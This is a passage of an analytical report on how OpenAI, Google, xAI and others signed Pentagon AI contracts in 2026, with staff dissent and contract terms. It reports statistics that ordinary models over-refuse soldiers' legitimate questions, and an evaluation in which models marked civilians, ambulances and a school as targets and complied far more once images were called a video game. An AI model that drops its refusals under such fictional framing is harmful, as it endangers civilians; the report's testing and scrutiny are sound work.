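A company can keep its own limits and still undercut a competitor that is negotiating for the same ones. By Friday afternoon, Anthropic and the Pentagon differed by only a few words on surveillance, according to people on both sides. But Michael already had a framework with OpenAI when the deadline passed, and the Pentagon didn't give Anthropic more time. Understanding AI concludes that OpenAI "gave the Pentagon what it wanted and undercut Anthropic in the process", and that OpenAI's willingness to accommodate the Pentagon probably made it easier for Michael to take a hard line.

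OpenAI probably weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, whether or not Altman wanted to, by giving officials the prospect of a credible replacement for Claude within months. xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes", but officials did not regard its model, Grok, as a full alternative to Claude. Other facts make OpenAI's part look smaller. It lacked the security accreditation for the classified systems that ran Claude, so it could not have replaced Claude that weekend. The penalty might also have come anyway, because Trump had told Hegseth on Friday morning that he had a post ready ordering agencies to drop Anthropic.

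His request that every developer get the same terms is harder to interpret. It might have helped Anthropic settle its dispute with the government, which OpenAI said it had specifically asked the government to try to resolve. But it would also have made OpenAI's compromise the industry standard, including "all lawful purposes" and a weapons clause that follows Pentagon policy. Michael told a podcast that he wanted to give all suppliers "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy, Fortune (2026) reported. Identical terms would have made it easier to replace one company with another.

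Altman's opposition to the designation is better evidence of good faith, because he was publicly criticising an important new customer. He said he had moved fast to calm the conflict, and that OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the deal led to a de-escalation. Hegseth signed the designation the day after OpenAI announced its revised terms.

Anthropic's refusal also influenced OpenAI's contract. Tillipman attributes the March revision to public backlash, not formal legal review, and much of that backlash came from people who compared OpenAI's terms with those Anthropic had refused to give up. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some customers were moving to Claude. Without Anthropic's public refusal, OpenAI might never have faced questions about purchased data, and the Pentagon would have had little reason to reopen a contract it had just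 agreed to.

### Dissent and a resignation

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on aligning AI models with human intentions, wrote on X that the company had agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes and then added "window dressing". On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, announced that she had resigned over the deal. Several outlets called her the head of robotics, but The Decoder (2026) later corrected this, because Aditya Ramesh leads that division.

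Kalinowski wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but she objected that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", and that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. The revision three days after the announcement seems to support her criticism. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told the San Antonio Observer that the new wording was "definitely a step in the right direction", but that he would need to see the whole contract to judge it with any confidence.

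### How OpenAI has managed the limits since

More than ten weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still described some of its safeguards in the future tense. In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "will incorporate technical guardrails" and that embedded staff "will provide oversight". This wording was accurate if its models were not yet running on the classified networks, which may have been the case. The letter was also milder about violations. In February OpenAI had mentioned termination, but now it said it would work with the Pentagon "to remediate" any noncompliant activity it found.

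In July OpenAI published general principles for national security work, after consulting employees and an outside expert, David Kris. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that the principles apply to the existing Pentagon contract, repeats the three red lines and calls them consistent with the new principles. It also endorses legislation on the riskiest military uses.

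The principles are looser about weapons than the February red line. OpenAI now opposes the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". It says this requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints, but not to decide on every action a system takes. The principles allow some uses in targeting, subject to heightened scrutiny. An hour-long drone hunt for vehicles could satisfy both Directive 3000.09 and these principles. A plain reading of the February red line, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", would forbid the same mission if an OpenAI model were choosing the vehicles. OpenAI may see no conflict, but the principles are a better guide to what it would refuse.

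On surveillance, the principles rule out "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection and analysis, which is closer to the February wording than to the March revision. But they also specifically prohibit, for instance, retaliating against people who exercise their rights and inferring sensitive traits to disadvantage someone. OpenAI plans to develop the principles case by case, as in common law, but has promised to share the resulting precedents only within the company. Outsiders will learn when the principles change, but not necessarily which contract prompted the change.

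OpenAI has meanwhile hired more people from the Pentagon. On 2 November it announced that Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary who had left the government two months earlier, would advise it on national security modernisation. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an academic's concern about conflicts of interest. Caroline Zier, formerly deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives only that broader title in its text, despite its headline. Mulligan was once chief of staff to an Army secretary. Former officials know how the Pentagon interprets its own rules, which is useful to a company whose limits depend so heavily on those rules. They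 may also be more willing than most people to trust the Pentagon's interpretation. Understanding AI suspected this of Mulligan when she defended the first version of the contract.

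## Why did Google sign when many of its researchers objected?

Google probably signed mainly because its leaders had decided, before the government penalised Anthropic, to do more national security work. By late April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had also agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so refusing would no longer have kept AI out of the uses Google's researchers feared. It is harder to explain why Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had.

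### What Google agreed to

Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended Google's existing $200 million contract so that the military could use Gemini for classified work. Outsiders know the wording mainly from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises that report.

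The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agree that Gemini is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

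Lawyers normally write "shall not" when they want to prohibit something, and experts told Nolan that "should not" creates no obligation Google could enforce. The phrase about human oversight weakens the sentence further, because it seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons. Read literally, the sentence means the parties don't object to mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight. This clause mentions target selection, unlike OpenAI's published weapons clause, but says only that it should not happen without oversight.

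Suppose a military agency wants to match purchased phone records to the residents of a city. Under OpenAI's revised contract, the agency would have to argue that it wasn't deliberately tracking Americans. Under Google's contract, the agency could agree that nobody should use Gemini this way and then do it anyway, because the use is arguably lawful and Google cannot veto it. If Gemini refused the task, the government could ask Google to change the filter.

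Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reads the filter clause in much the same way. He told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that blocked a lawful use, and that its deal lacked even the guarantee OpenAI seemed to have obtained against some kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine that guarantee. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

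Google describes what it supplies as API access, which means that the Pentagon's software sends requests to Google's standard commercial model, not one built specially for the Pentagon, and receives answers. Google could scan an ordinary customer's requests for misuse. But classified networks aren't connected to the public internet, and The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* concludes that Google cannot see the queries there or what the military does with the answers. API access therefore doesn't mean that Google supervises how the Pentagon uses the model.

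### How Google defended the deal

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote to staff the next day that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days and that democracies would benefit if it stayed engaged with governments. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* reports that Walker also called AI tools inappropriate for domestic mass surveillance, and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He said Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs".

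By then Anthropic was the only major developer still refusing, so Walker presumably meant the approaches of OpenAI and xAI. Google could treat their contracts as normal industry practice, which was much harder for OpenAI to do in February.

Walker also pointed out that governments can already run open-source AI on their own systems, including for national security. This does limit what any company can prevent by refusing. But it is a less convincing reason to supply Gemini, because a military satisfied with open-source models would have had little need to negotiate for Google's.

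Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had made a similar argument in April 2025. Critics of the Pentagon deal often quote his claim that "Nothing's changed about our principles", but he was talking about Google's decision that February to drop its bans on weapons and surveillance. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, had asked whether he had compromised. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it had agreed not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes.

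Hassabis denied it. He said the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Two months earlier, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) quoted him as saying, "We're the same people who we were yesterday".

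Hassabis had a point, because the 2018 principles already included a test of this kind. But Google has dropped its outright ban on weapons and will now consider them case by case, which is a change of principles in the sense most people would care about.

The classified deal also makes the remaining test hard to apply, because Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of a particular use it never learns about. It could still judge the contract as a whole and decide that helping the American military does more good than harm, but that is a much looser standard than the one Hassabis described.

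### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

The most detailed account of the opposition inside Google is *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, a research scientist who spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team. It gives one participant's view, and Turner is openly disappointed in several of the people he describes. Other reporting confirms the petition and his approach to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, but the account of what happened to his written proposal rests mostly on his word.

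Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon started pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use".

Turner thought Google could ignore resignation threats from a hundred engineers, but not from a handful of people it would struggle to replace. Even a small group had a collective action problem, because Google could offer the most senior members large bonuses to stay, and once a few accepted, the others would no longer know who was still committed. Turner therefore built his plan around one person, Dean, who was Google's 30th employee, helped lead the Gemini project, and had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

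In late February Turner wrote a petition to Dean. Turner says about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. The signatories asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed their red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Financial Times later reported. Dean wrote on X at the time that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment. In March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

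Turner hoped Dean would go beyond public support and tell Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that he would leave if Google signed. Turner expected Pichai to ask what it would take to keep Dean, so Dean would need something specific to ask for. Turner took holiday to write it, and produced 25 pages of contract language and rules for internal review.

The contract language was meant to rule out autonomous targeting without human control and profiling people without individual suspicion, but to allow uses such as missile defence. Allowing such uses would have dealt with the example Emil Michael used against Anthropic's terms. A review body would advise Dean and Pichai on government contracts. To make the plan tolerable for the business, Turner gave Google's cloud division two of the body's seven seats and limited any delay to ten days.

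Pichai could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose it. Before dissolving the body, Google would have to disclose any problems the body had found that Google had not fixed. Turner had seen Google drop its 2018 limits and wanted to make that harder to do quietly. He also included some demands he expected to trade away, such as a right for the body to appeal to Alphabet's board.

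Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not described the rest of the conversation. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him not to expect an answer for months.

That was too slow, because the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts by early July. Turner says he explained this to the senior staff and never received their assessment. He learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. through a Signal group chat, because Google had not announced it internally. He left on 9 June.

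Turner is "comfortable guessing" that Dean never threatened to resign, because he expects such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. This seems too confident. Dean may have made the threat and failed, or the Pentagon may have rejected any binding limit. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his proposal. He answers that Google could then have walked away, and that it might have formed a coalition with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had shown some independence earlier. But OpenAI had announced its own deal two weeks before he finished writing, so the coalition would have had to form in February.

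If Turner's account is right, Google had a detailed alternative for almost four weeks before it signed, and its senior policy staff never told him what was wrong with it. They may have had good reasons, such as negotiations they could not discuss with him. Either way, a researcher with a specific plan had no real chance to influence the contract through Google's usual channels.

### The letter to Pichai

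On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees called on Pichai to refuse. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Other outlets gave slightly lower totals, and one DeepMind researcher later told Nolan that the number had reached about a thousand. The Next Web reported that a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

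Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the staff as writing, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power". They asked Google to reject all classified work because they saw no other way to guarantee that the company would not become associated with serious harm. This went much further than the position of Anthropic, which had supplied Claude for classified work and wanted to continue. Turner signed although he thought the signatories had drawn the line in the wrong place.

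The demand makes sense if Google cannot monitor a classified network, because a narrower promise would then depend on trusting the Pentagon. It left Google's managers with little to offer, though, short of abandoning the negotiations. Turner's proposal left much more room for compromise, but far fewer people knew about it.

The letter probably came too late to change the terms. Newsweek's *Pentagon Weighs Google's Gemini AI for Military Use After Anthropic Fallout* describes mid-April reports of talks over classified use, and the contract must have been nearly ready by 27 April. The speed of the decision still shocked DeepMind researchers, according to the Financial Times, and opponents shifted to asking for more transparency and better oversight. Nolan's source said some employees did not know about the letter or the deal because Google had told them so little.

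A few of the objectors left Google. In June a director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, having concluded that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, 2026). By October the BBC had found others who had left or were preparing to leave, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026).

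### Jeff Dean's departure

On 5 August Pichai announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior Google engineer. Pichai said they were leaving on good terms and that Google was investing in the new company (SiliconANGLE, *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams*, 2026). In his farewell, Dean told his former colleagues that working with them had been "an absolute pleasure" (quoted in The Decoder, *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*).

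Whether the Pentagon deal influenced Dean's departure is unknown. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions employees who publicly resigned over the deal, but treats Dean's exit separately. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) does not attribute his departure to the contract. It describes several other problems at the lab: Google had repeatedly delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, competitors had hired some of its best-known researchers, and staff were exhausted.

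Turner welcomed the news and wrote that Dean had now honoured his 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information tied the departure to the deal. Dean had stayed for more than three months after Google signed, and Google is an investor in his new company. It seems more likely that he left to pursue an opportunity than to protest. But people often leave a job for several reasons, and a founder has little incentive to criticise a former employer that is also an investor.

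### Existing policy, money or fear?

Google had been moving towards a deal like this since it dropped its bans in February 2025. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) reported that the Pentagon chose Gemini that December for GenAI.mil, its AI platform for about three million staff. TechSpot reported that in January 2026 Tom Lue, a vice president, told DeepMind staff the company was "leaning more" into national security work, and that Hassabis said he was comfortable with Google's position.

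Google had also reportedly accepted broad terms for unclassified work before the government penalised anyone, so the penalty cannot explain its first concession. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February, eight days before Anthropic's deadline, that Google, OpenAI and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

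It could still explain the second. One of Axios' sources said "all lawful use" hardly mattered on unclassified systems, where people mostly wanted help with their slides. A senior official was confident that Google and OpenAI would accept the same standard for classified work, but others close to the talks were much less sure. Turner says senior managers were still assuring him in March that Google's leaders would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. The managers may have been guessing, or the leaders may have changed their minds as competitors signed.

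The contract itself was too small to tempt Google much. The full $200 million would be about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue of more than $400 billion, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) describes defence AI as "immaterial" to the total. Google may have cared more about the business that could follow. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Axios that the company needed to depend less on advertising, and a supplier whose model already runs on classified networks is well placed to win larger cloud contracts. After leaving Project Maven in 2018, Google had watched Palantir build a large business on it.

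Google was also investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web, so it would gain if customers rewarded Anthropic for refusing. This makes it less likely that Google signed to damage a competitor.

Officials hoped the treatment of Anthropic would influence the other companies. One acknowledged to Axios in February that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with the other three. Nolan notes that Google could argue refusing the clause would expose it to significant legal and business risks.

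In some ways Google had more to fear than Anthropic. It held many federal contracts, and courts had ruled in 2024 and 2025, in cases brought by the Justice Department, that it had illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology. The government could therefore hurt Google without designating it a supply chain risk. Turner raised both the contracts and the antitrust exposure in a memo warning managers that Google was likely to give in. His memo is evidence of what Google could have feared, but there is no comparable evidence of what its leaders discussed. But Google could survive a penalty more easily than Anthropic, and the Pentagon would have disrupted its new AI platform by excluding Google, which supplied it.

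Google's decision makes sense even without fear of a penalty. In the two-company example, a developer that loses 4 by accepting unrestricted use will still accept once it is sure its rival has, even with no penalty for refusing. By April Google could see that OpenAI and xAI had signed. The threat of a penalty would have changed its choice only if accepting meant a loss above 5, and the muted public reaction suggests that the loss was not that large. The researcher who spoke to Nolan suspected that, after the criticism of OpenAI, Google was hoping people had "moved on".

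Google did turn down one military project in these months. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, even though its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

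According to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, Anthropic had entered the same contest after deciding that its proposal did not cross its red lines, but the Pentagon did not select it. Google may therefore have been more cautious than Anthropic on this project. The later stages covered sharing information about targets and controlling drones from "launch to termination", which would have been hard to reconcile with a promise to stay away from weapons.

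The withdrawal and the April deal fit a distinction Hassabis drew in his 2025 interview with Perrigo. He treated general AI models as a commodity, because anyone could download something nearly as good, but said Google would be more selective about custom work. Google's ethics reviewers could examine the drone project because they knew what it was for. When the Pentagon uses Gemini on a classified network, the reviewers have no project to examine, even if an officer asks the model for help with a drone swarm.

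The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials also hesitated to rely on Google, which had left Maven after staff protests, and that the brief signed by Dean and other Google employees had added to their concern. They worried that Google might agree to broad military use of its AI and later back out again. This may help explain why Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's, because a customer that expects its supplier's staff to rebel has good reason to insist that the supplier can't veto anything and must adjust its filters on request. If the Pentagon did reason this way, the protests may have both delayed the deal and weakened its limits.

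## What did the other suppliers accept, and how far do limits differ now?

xAI reportedly accepted unrestricted use in February 2026, while Google accepted weak limits in April. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, and it announced them all under the phrase "lawful operational use". The companies' written limits still differ, but they are a poor predictor of what the models will do when asked to find a target.

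### xAI accepts first

xAI reached its agreement before the government penalised Anthropic. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a July letter to Hegseth, cites an Axios report of 23 February that the military would use Grok on classified systems. The next day Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. That was a stretch for OpenAI and Google, but it seems to have been true of xAI.

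xAI made its choice before the designation, so the designation can't explain it. xAI may have noticed the threats against Anthropic, but its commercial position seems enough to explain the choice. It had entered the military market late. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office named xAI alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with a $200 million ceiling for each (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). But *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025) describes an earlier letter from Warren, which cited reports that xAI was a "late-in-the-game addition" and that nobody had considered it for such a contract before March 2025. Warren was also worried about a series of antisemitic posts Grok had generated.

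xAI had a lot to gain from accepting and probably little to lose. It was already trying to sell to the whole government, and Fortune (2025) reported that its "Grok for Government" products had joined a purchasing list open to every federal agency. It had no reputation for restraint in military work that a broad contract could damage, although Musk had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. In the two-company example, xAI looks like a developer with a low r, which accepts regardless of what its rivals do.

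Officials did not regard Grok as a full alternative to Claude, but xAI's agreement still ended any chance of a unanimous refusal.

### The May 2026 agreements

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published on 1 May, lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is included because xAI had become part of it. Many reports give seven companies because the morning's press release left out Oracle, which joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI already had classified agreements, according to Curry's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (2026).

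The agreements cover networks that handle secret data and the most highly classified systems. The announcement describes the permitted use only as "lawful operational use", but the contracts may still contain other limits. OpenAI's contract, for example, allows all lawful purposes but has a clause against deliberately tracking Americans. Outsiders can't tell which of the other companies, if any, obtained something similar. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that several were still finalising the details, so some may not have known their own final terms on 1 May. The Pentagon also did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying.

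Two months later Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the permission for lawful use on classified systems. She requested the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether the terms were identical and whether any company had received narrower language that the Pentagon never offered Anthropic. The answers would also matter to the companies, because a developer can't ask for a clause that a competitor has if it doesn't know the clause exists.

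Not all eight companies that signed gave something up, either. Emil Michael told CNBC that he had recruited companies that keep their models proprietary, open-source developers, and infrastructure companies "like Microsoft and AWS". An infrastructure company that rents out computing power may have had no red line to abandon. Of the eight, only OpenAI and Google had a recent history of public limits on surveillance or weapons that their contracts could contradict. Amazon and Microsoft had restricted the use of facial recognition by police, but not by the military.

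Microsoft filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the government, then signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. These actions are compatible, because a company can think the government should not punish a supplier for refusing a contract term and still be willing to accept that term itself. Microsoft had argued since 2018 that it could influence military technology better by staying in the market. Its brief could help other companies refuse, since a court ruling against the penalty would reduce what a company would lose by refusing alone (P in the example), but they would still be refusing without Microsoft.

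The agreements served Michael's aim of not depending on a single developer. Warren quotes a New York Times report that officials also hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use", and she thinks the Pentagon was using the other suppliers to apply pressure. The two motives are plausible and compatible. As of late 2026, Anthropic had not accepted the clause.

### What the released contracts show

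More evidence about the contracts came out in September, after The Intercept sued for them under freedom of information law. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, with some later amendments.

The four companies began with similar contracts. Each agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". All four contracts also provide for the company and the Pentagon to share data with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told Biddle she was struck by engineers "working in lockstep" with the military. Anthropic was as involved as the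 others, and its later dispute with the Pentagon concerned two exceptions to a close working relationship.

The papers show much less about the terms that divided the companies in 2026. By September, the Pentagon had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. The terms Google and xAI accepted for classified work are therefore known only from press reports.

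One of the OpenAI documents, an amended contract labelled P00003, caused an argument. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the contract requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which the contract defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February, according to a separate document that it and the government signed that day.

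OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. According to its spokesperson, the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon took it out. The government's account changed several times. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date for providing it. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

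The word "active" allows for an earlier contract that contained the phrase, but OpenAI's denial does not. That flat denial is somewhat easier to believe because the signed version could prove it wrong. But The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading about mission models, but it doesn't settle the question because the Pentagon redacted all the text under that heading.

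Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, some weeks before its deadline for Anthropic. The request was understandable, since a bomb disposal team, for example, needs a model that will discuss explosives. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary language models refuse many legitimate questions from soldiers, especially about violence, terrorism and military technology, though soldiers may need the answers quickly. They tested 31 public models and three military ones and found refusal rates as high as 98.2%.

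A refusal rate counts all refusals together. If OpenAI trained a model to refuse as little as possible, it would remove the refusals that enforce its red lines along with the pointless ones, unless the contract distinguished between them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". Altman's assurance that the government would not make OpenAI override a model's refusal offers less protection if the delivered model hardly ever refuses.

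### How models respond to targeting tasks

In November the evaluation company Vals AI tested whether publicly sold models, not the versions the Pentagon uses, would help find targets. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three experiments, which covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

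For the first, the researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 cameras in it to imitate the views from observation drones, bombers and the small drones that crash into their targets. An image model then made the frames look like real footage, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой*, a Russian report on the study. Each model received a frame and an instruction to mark the military targets.

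Every model tested marked targets at least some of the time. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, each marked at least one target in 71% of trials, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%. When the researchers added that the images came from a video game, GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 92%. With the same addition, the rate for another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rose from 36% to 82%. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of all the models complied at once and almost all did after the mention of a game.

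These rates measure willingness to help, so marking an ambulance counts the same as correctly marking a tank. However, Vals AI reports that models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers.

The second experiment more closely resembled the use of an autonomous weapon. A model looked at images from an observation drone and reported whether it could see people. After each positive report, the researchers simulated a strike and showed the model the aftermath. In one version the model also chose where the drone should fly next. Most models carried on after they had seen casualties. In a run that Vals AI published, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and was shown an image of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. According to Antipov, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in one run, but only after eight strikes, whose victims included children and a surrendering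 soldier. In one scenario it refused to continue in about 90% of runs. When the researchers restyled the same images to look like a game, the refusal rate fell to about 20%.

For the third experiment, the researchers used real satellite images of Minab, the Iranian city where an American strike on a school killed more than 150 people in February 2026. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, and the school stood next to a military complex. EconoTimes gives the share of trials in which some of the models marked the school as a target:

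| Model | Plain request | Described as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

Vals AI ran 32 trials for each figure, so the two results for Claude differ by one trial. Zero out of 32 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. The gap between Claude and the OpenAI models on a plain request is much too large to be due to chance.

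Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target on the satellite images in 6% of trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 92%, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026). Both figures count any target, including the real military complex. Claude thus became far more likely to mark targets within a year, the same year that Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business over a limit on autonomous weapons.

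That is less hypocritical than it sounds, because Anthropic had always been willing to let the military use Claude to suggest targets, provided a person decided whether to attack. Later models may also be better at reading satellite images, or less inclined to refuse routine analyst work. In the second experiment, where nobody reviewed the model's reports before a strike, Claude refused quite often until the researchers disguised the images.

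Still, these were ordinary commercial models, and Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples broke its rules. OpenAI said it was working on training updates to cover drones. Neither company blocked the requests with a safeguard outside the model. Vals AI never encountered a blocking classifier, although Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had mentioned a new one in September. That classifier may have covered other kinds of request. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had already recommended stronger safeguards for military use at Anthropic, the one large developer that had refused the Pentagon's clause.

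In its study, Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon, whether their choices would comply with the law of war, or how they would perform in American military systems. It also did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which it says they typically refuse to do. General-purpose models were still impractical for guiding a drone in flight.

EconoTimes reports that a user could have a model label thousands of hours of battlefield footage and then train a much smaller targeting system on the results. The smaller system could run on a drone. This is a serious gap in OpenAI's argument that its models cannot power autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud. Withdrawing the cloud model later would not affect a targeting system already trained with its help.

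When asked plainly to mark targets, OpenAI's models were more restrained than Anthropic's, although OpenAI had accepted the weaker contract clause on weapons. The published examples from the second experiment suggest that Anthropic's models were more restrained there. A company's contract position therefore doesn't predict how its models behave. Much of the difference also disappears when the prompt says the picture comes from a game, which a model can't check.

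### Why downloadable models weaken a refusal

A developer that refuses to sell to the military can withhold a model only if it controls access to it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, change the model, and close a customer's account. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains that anyone who has the weights can reuse and modify the model.

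The agency with a year of phone location records could copy a downloadable model onto its own computers, disconnect them from the internet, and run the whole analysis there. The developer would have no requests to screen and no account to close. If the model refused, the agency's engineers could retrain it until it stopped refusing. A licence that forbade the work would be very hard to enforce.

Downloadable models also trail the best closed ones by only a few months, according to the Centre for Future Generations. That lag probably matters most for planning an operation or attacking a well-defended computer network, where the Pentagon would want the strongest model available.

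The May agreements suggest that officials see downloadable models partly as protection against another refusal. Michael told CNBC that open-source suppliers were "a new effort" at the Pentagon. One of them was Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. When Warren asked in July why the Pentagon had chosen it, Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, so part of this protection was not yet in place.

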